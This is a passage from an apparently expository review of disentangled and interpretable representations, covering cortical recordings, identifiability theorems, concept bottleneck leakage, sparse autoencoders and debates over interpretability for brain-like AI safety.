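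Simon and colleagues also required every combination of factors to be possible, but their axes come from the factors' effects on the image rather than, as here, from the energy needed to keep firing rates positive. This energy penalty removes the freedom to rotate the code, as separate noise does in a VAE. The main theorem covers single-number variables and one measure of energy, but the paper extends the central result to other measures and to variables such as angles.

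The theory does not easily fit the monkey recordings. In the hidden-context task, every combination of context, value and action occurred, so a code that only had to store these variables efficiently should have used single-variable neurons, but those were rare. The cortex may need nonlinear combinations of these variables for later decisions, a need that the simplest version of the theory leaves out. The variables that matter to the monkey may also differ from the three the experimenters listed.

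### Tasks that shape the geometry

Abstract directions can also arise from the demands of behaviour, without any constraint on individual neurons. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained simple feedforward networks to perform several tasks on the same inputs. The networks developed abstract representations whether they learned from correct answers or from rewards. These representations let them learn new tasks from few examples and generalise reliably.

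This is probably because one internal code has to support many different readouts. If one task depends on $2u + v$ and another on $u - 3v$, a code that keeps $u$ and $v$ along consistent directions works for both. Memorising an answer for each combination of inputs would not work very well for either task on a new combination.

In a smaller test of the same idea, Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. For any of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, a linear decoder could then tell almost perfectly from the last hidden layer which group a digit belonged to. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report had a CCGP significantly above chance.

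In both studies, which variables became abstract depended on the tasks, which people had chosen. This was true even for the monkeys, since rewards taught them that context mattered. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the many behaviours of an animal in the wild could have the same effect, which would make abstract codes common in higher areas of the brain. If so, the organised directions in the cortex are not evidence that learning from observations alone can find them.

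### Reading a single neuron

If an experimenter records only the first neuron in the three-neuron example and measures a rate of 10, the monkey could be in the first context without a reward or in the second context with one. The experimenter cannot determine either variable from that neuron alone, but could determine both exactly from all three. An experimenter who recorded only in the first context would see the neuron fire more when there was a reward, and might call it a reward neuron without learning that its rate also depends on context.

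A label for a single neuron is therefore safest when the experimenter has varied the other variables and found that the response does not change with them. The label should also be checked at different times during the response, because of the switch in face cells. The face results suggest that single neurons can sometimes be informative in this way, at least where one kind of input dominates. In most of the cortex, populations are more informative than single neurons. Labels for units in artificial networks call for the same caution.

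Decoding from a population also has a difficulty, because someone must specify which conditions belong together. Bernardi and colleagues could test every way of splitting eight conditions into two equal groups, since there were only 35. Sixteen conditions would allow 6,435 such splits, and most natural situations have no fixed list of conditions to split.

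## From separated variables to readable ones

An experimenter who decodes a variable from the cortex has to decide in advance what to look for. Designers of artificial systems hope to avoid that by making the internal variables readable from the start. Their argument has four premises:

1. The learner's data and architecture meet an identifiability condition, so training recovers the variables that generated the data.
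2. Those variables are ones that people use.
3. Someone can tell which learned coordinate stands for which variable.
4. The system keeps its information in those variables and nowhere else.

If all four conditions are true, a person can read what the system represents. These conditions are much easier to satisfy for a video of two balls, which has ten variables, than for a world model with millions.

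### Whether the conditions scale

The identifiability proofs assume conditions such as perpendicular effects, sparse changes, or objects that share no pixels. Researchers can build artificial data that meet these conditions, but nobody can check the learned variables against the true factors of a kitchen video.

Some conditions also become more demanding as the number of variables grows. For normally distributed variables, the iVAE theorem requires 21 values of its second variable when there are ten variables, and would require 2,000,001 when there are a million. The strongest results on interventions would require two million data sets for a million variables. A condition such as perpendicular effects requires no extra data, but it already fails for brightening a lamp and repainting a ball, and with a million variables it would have to hold for about 500 billion pairs.

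Object-centric models reduce this burden because all slots share one format. This helps with scenes such as a room full of furniture, but much less with knowledge that isn't about the visible properties of objects.

### Variables that people use

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) points out that the concepts people find meaningful are often statistically dependent, and gives "apple" and "red" as an example. A learner restricted to independent coordinates could keep "apple" but would have to replace "red" with something like how red a thing is compared with others of its kind. On that scale, a dull red apple scores low and an equally red pear scores high. Anyone who tested the coordinate only on apples would think it measured redness.

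Methods that allow dependent factors avoid this mistake, but they still assume that each factor can vary while the others stay fixed. This is true of colour, since someone can paint an apple blue, but it is much less clear for "promise". Suppose a woman in a video borrows a book and says "I'll bring it back tomorrow". Whether she has made a promise depends on her tone, on what the two people expect of each other, and on whether she is joking. Nobody can change whether it is a promise without changing at least one of these. "Promise" summarises several other variables, so a theorem about separate factors gives no reason to expect a coordinate for it.

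"Intention" raises a different difficulty, because a hand reaching for a cup can look the same whether the person means to drink from it or wash it. Most of the theorems require each observation to determine every latent variable, but an image of the reaching hand may not determine the intention. Later frames usually reveal it, so representing it helps a model predict video. But an experimenter cannot set an intention directly, because asking someone to wash the cup also changes what that person believes and expects.

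A network may still represent promises and intentions well, perhaps as patterns across many coordinates. But the proofs apply better to position and hue than to the concepts an engineer would most like to find in an assistant or a household robot.

### Naming variables with a few labels

Even in a perfectly disentangled code, the coordinates can come in any order. If two pictures differ only in hue, the coordinate that changes between them is the one for hue. Nine such pairs, each for a different factor, would be enough to identify all ten coordinates of the ball system, the last by elimination. Labels can also help with the harder task of finding a disentangled code in the first place.

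In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four standard image sets to see how few labels are enough. In one experiment, they trained the usual VAE methods without labels, in groups of 36 models that differed in penalty strength and random seed. They then chose the best model in each group using only 100 labelled images, which is 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

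MIG and DCI scores computed from those 100 images agreed well with most of the scores computed from 10,000. SAP was less reliable, partly because the car-type factor in Cars3D has 183 possible values, and 100 images cannot show them all.

The labels could also be rough. Rounding every factor to at most five values did no apparent harm, and making a tenth of the labels random did only a little. Labelling only two factors hurt more, though the scores remained useful. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many factors coarsely instead of a few precisely. Adding a simple loss that used the same labels during training gave better results than using them only to choose a model.

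This result largely removes the problem of choosing among random seeds, at least for images with a few known factors. The method is not strictly unsupervised, because the learner sees some values of the true factors, so the 2019 impossibility theorem does not apply. The team acknowledges that the method also needs observations that people can interpret.

Tiwari and colleagues tried something similar on scenes with several objects. Their model combines slot attention with a VAE and reserves separate parts of each slot's vector for position, shape, colour, size and material. The table shows how accurately it predicted each property on CLEVR as the labelled share of the 70,000 images increased. The first row gives the accuracy of random guessing.

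| Images with labels | Size (%) | Material (%) | Shape (%) | Colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, guessing | 50 | 50 | 33 | 13 |
| 1% | 88 | 84 | 71 | 22 |
| 15% | 97 | 94 | 84 | 79 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 93 | 91 |

With 700 labelled images, the model learned size and shape fairly well but did little better than guessing on colour. Tiwari and colleagues explain that surface properties vary more in appearance and so need more labels. That may be right, but the weakness is surprising because the method is built on slot attention, which usually relies heavily on colour to separate objects.

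Small errors in several variables add up when a decision depends on all of them. The team gave the properties named by the model to a program that searches for logical rules. When 25% of the images had labels, the model named 82% of colours and 84% of shapes correctly, but the program could not learn the rule "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube". If those errors are independent, the model gets both colours and both shapes right in only about 47% of cases. The program learned the rule when 75% of the images had labels.

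The same arithmetic is discouraging for large world models. If people could read every variable with 99% accuracy, they would read a plan that involves 100 variables without error only 37% of the time. Labelling 100 images for ten factors takes 1,000 judgements, but labelling them for a million factors takes 100 million, which is about 70 years of full-time work at five seconds each. Most of those factors would not appear in 100 images.

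### Information that escapes the readable variables

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then makes its decision from that list alone. A doctor could therefore check whether the model had recognised the right symptoms before accepting its diagnosis.

The list of concepts can carry more information than its labels suggest. Suppose a model's only concept is "the ball is red", expressed as a probability, and the second part of the model has to predict whether the ball will hit the right-hand wall. Training both parts together rewards the first for outputting 0.90 when a red ball is far from the wall and 0.99 when it is close. A person reads both numbers as "red", but the second part can use the difference to infer the ball's position. Researchers call this leakage. A probability given to three decimal places has 100 possible values between 0.900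 and 0.999, enough to carry about 6.6 bits of hidden information while the model still gets every colour right.

Rounding the probability to yes or no closes this channel, but it also limits the information the second part receives. Ten yes-or-no concepts can take only 1,024 combinations of values. If the named concepts do not cover everything the task needs, the model has to perform worse or pass the missing information another way. Slots can leak too. Brady and colleagues found that slots with spare capacity stored information about other objects.

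Tiwari and colleagues use the strict version, so their reasoning step receives symbols such as "red" instead of the slot's numbers. They tested the system on photographs of skin lesions against several alternatives, including the pretrained network DINOv2. With labels for 1% of the images, their model diagnosed 66% of lesions correctly and DINOv2 82%. With 15% the figures were 80% and 88%, and with 75% the two were about equal. On lesions from another collection, their model did better than DINOv2 when only 1% of the images had labels (75% against 69%) but slightly worse at every higher percentage. DINOv2 also had far more pretraining, so these figures do not isolate the effect of readable variables on accuracy.

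One result does suggest that slots, which make some variables readable, can make others harder to represent. The rule "melanoma on the back" requires both a diagnosis and the part of the body. The two-slot version of the model almost always failed to support this rule, while an ordinary VAE that described the whole photograph in one vector succeeded, though only with labels for 75% of the images. Tiwari and colleagues think this happened because the part of the body is a property of the whole picture, which a model that divides pictures into objects handles badly.

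An engineer can test a small model for leakage by deleting the unnamed coordinates and measuring how much worse the predictions become. If they become much worse, the unnamed coordinates hold important information. A large world model would almost certainly fail this test, because people have names for only part of the information it would need.

### Extracting features from an ordinary network

The rival approach is to train an ordinary network for performance and look for readable variables afterwards. The main obstacle is that single units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things, as many cortical neurons do. The leading explanation, which some researchers dispute, is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once.

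Suppose two neurons must represent three features. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two neurons' activity, with 120 degrees between directions. When only the first feature is active, a readout along its direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the false negative signals. Each neuron helps represent more than one feature, so the three directions have simple meanings but the individual neurons don't.

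A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. It turns a network's activity $a$ at one layer into a much longer list $z$, in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the activity as $Dz$, where each column of $D$ is one feature's direction. A common way to train it is to minimise

$$\lVert a - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert z_i \rvert,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favours sparse lists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as classical sparse coding applied to a network's activity instead of to images or sound.

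Sparsity can answer the question that independence left open. In the example with three features, if only one is active at a time, all the data lie on three lines from the origin, and a code with one active feature per input has to use those three directions. Mathematicians have proved more general results, but these require enough variety in how the features combine. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

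Partial overlap can also lead to the wrong features. Suppose the network represents "red" and "apple" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and every apple in the data is red but many other things are red too. With one feature for each concept, a red apple activates two features, for a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. If the autoencoder instead has a "red apple" feature pointing halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can describe the apple, with a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the second solution, in which the "red" feature is inactive for red apples. Researchers call this feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a feature for words that start with the letter L, which may not respond to "lion" if another feature represents that word. Someone who relied on the label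 "starts with L" would miss such words.

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features when they are trained on the same data in the same order but start from different random weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and its two features pointed within about 46 degrees of each other. In a small language model with 160 million parameters, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 were. When they compared nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

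Shared features were easier to describe on average, but unshared features could also be meaningful. One feature with no close match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test, above the average of 0.72. Any single autoencoder therefore probably misses many features that a person would understand.

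Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger autoencoders agreed less, which weakens the hope that scale will lead to a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a list of the features it "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

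Paulo and Belrose blame training, which can stop at many different local optima. A proof that the best solution is unique doesn't show which solution training will reach. Methods with built-in structure have the same weakness, as the large differences between VAEs trained with different random seeds showed.

Sparse autoencoders are attractive in practice because they leave the original network unchanged, so its performance does not suffer, and they can already produce lists of 100,000 features or more. But because the network still uses its original activity, whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can affect the network's behaviour without appearing in any feature, much like information that leaks around a concept bottleneck.

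### What people expect of brain-like systems

Steven Byrnes does not think a more readable world model would solve the problem for brain-like AGI. Some people argue that such a model might be easier to understand than the inside of a language model. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he calls this "a red herring", because there would still be millions of entries to study, and they would keep changing. He adds that a company that keeps pausing its system to study it could lose to a more careless competitor that lets its own run at full speed.

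Designing a system to be readable answers some of these objections better than others. If engineers reserve part of a slot for colour, as Tiwari and colleagues did, that part can keep its meaning while the system learns, and nobody has to search for it. But a concept the system invents has no reserved place. The economic objection would also apply to any design that performs worse than an unrestricted one, at least in a market where safety does not attract buyers.

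Byrnes sees interpretability as one part of a plan. He has suggested training about 30,000 extra outputs alongside a brain-like system, one for every word in a dictionary, to indicate which concepts each of the system's thoughts resembles. This would give people readable signals without requiring a readable world model. The training would need a lot of labelled video, and he is unsure how well the outputs would work in unfamiliar situations.

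*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is much more hopeful. It suggests that a world model might store all its contents in a consistent format, so that people who understood the format could interpret everything "in one fell swoop". Slots, which share a format, are a modest example. According to the essay, this research is tractable and could lead fairly directly to a workable form of AI alignment.

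Part of this hope comes from AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that useful concepts come from the structure of the world and not just from the mind that learns them, so different learners should arrive at many of the same ones. Byrnes has objected that much of what people care about, such as honesty or even "daytime", is hard to describe in terms of objects with a location. Wentworth agrees that natural concepts need not be objects. Light readings across a town rise and fall together, so a learner can predict them all from one variable, daytime. By the same reasoning, people should be able to learn a concept that only the AI has fairly easily, as someone who grew up in a desert can learn what snow is.

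Byrnes expects that some of an advanced system's concepts will take people years of study, or will remain out of reach. The evidence does not settle this disagreement. The match between β-VAE coordinates and face cells suggests that different learners sometimes find the same variables. Sparse autoencoders may find different features only because of the method, since all of them were applied to the same network. Both results involve only concepts that people already have.

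Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* makes a different case for AI that people can understand, based on the failures of explanations added afterwards. It describes fifteen methods for highlighting the parts of an image that led to a network's decision. The methods still produced highlights that looked plausible to people when the network's last layer had random weights. Guide Labs develops interpretable models, so it has an interest in the argument. But it recommends a good test for either approach, checking that an explanation of a trained network changes when someone scrambles the network's weights.
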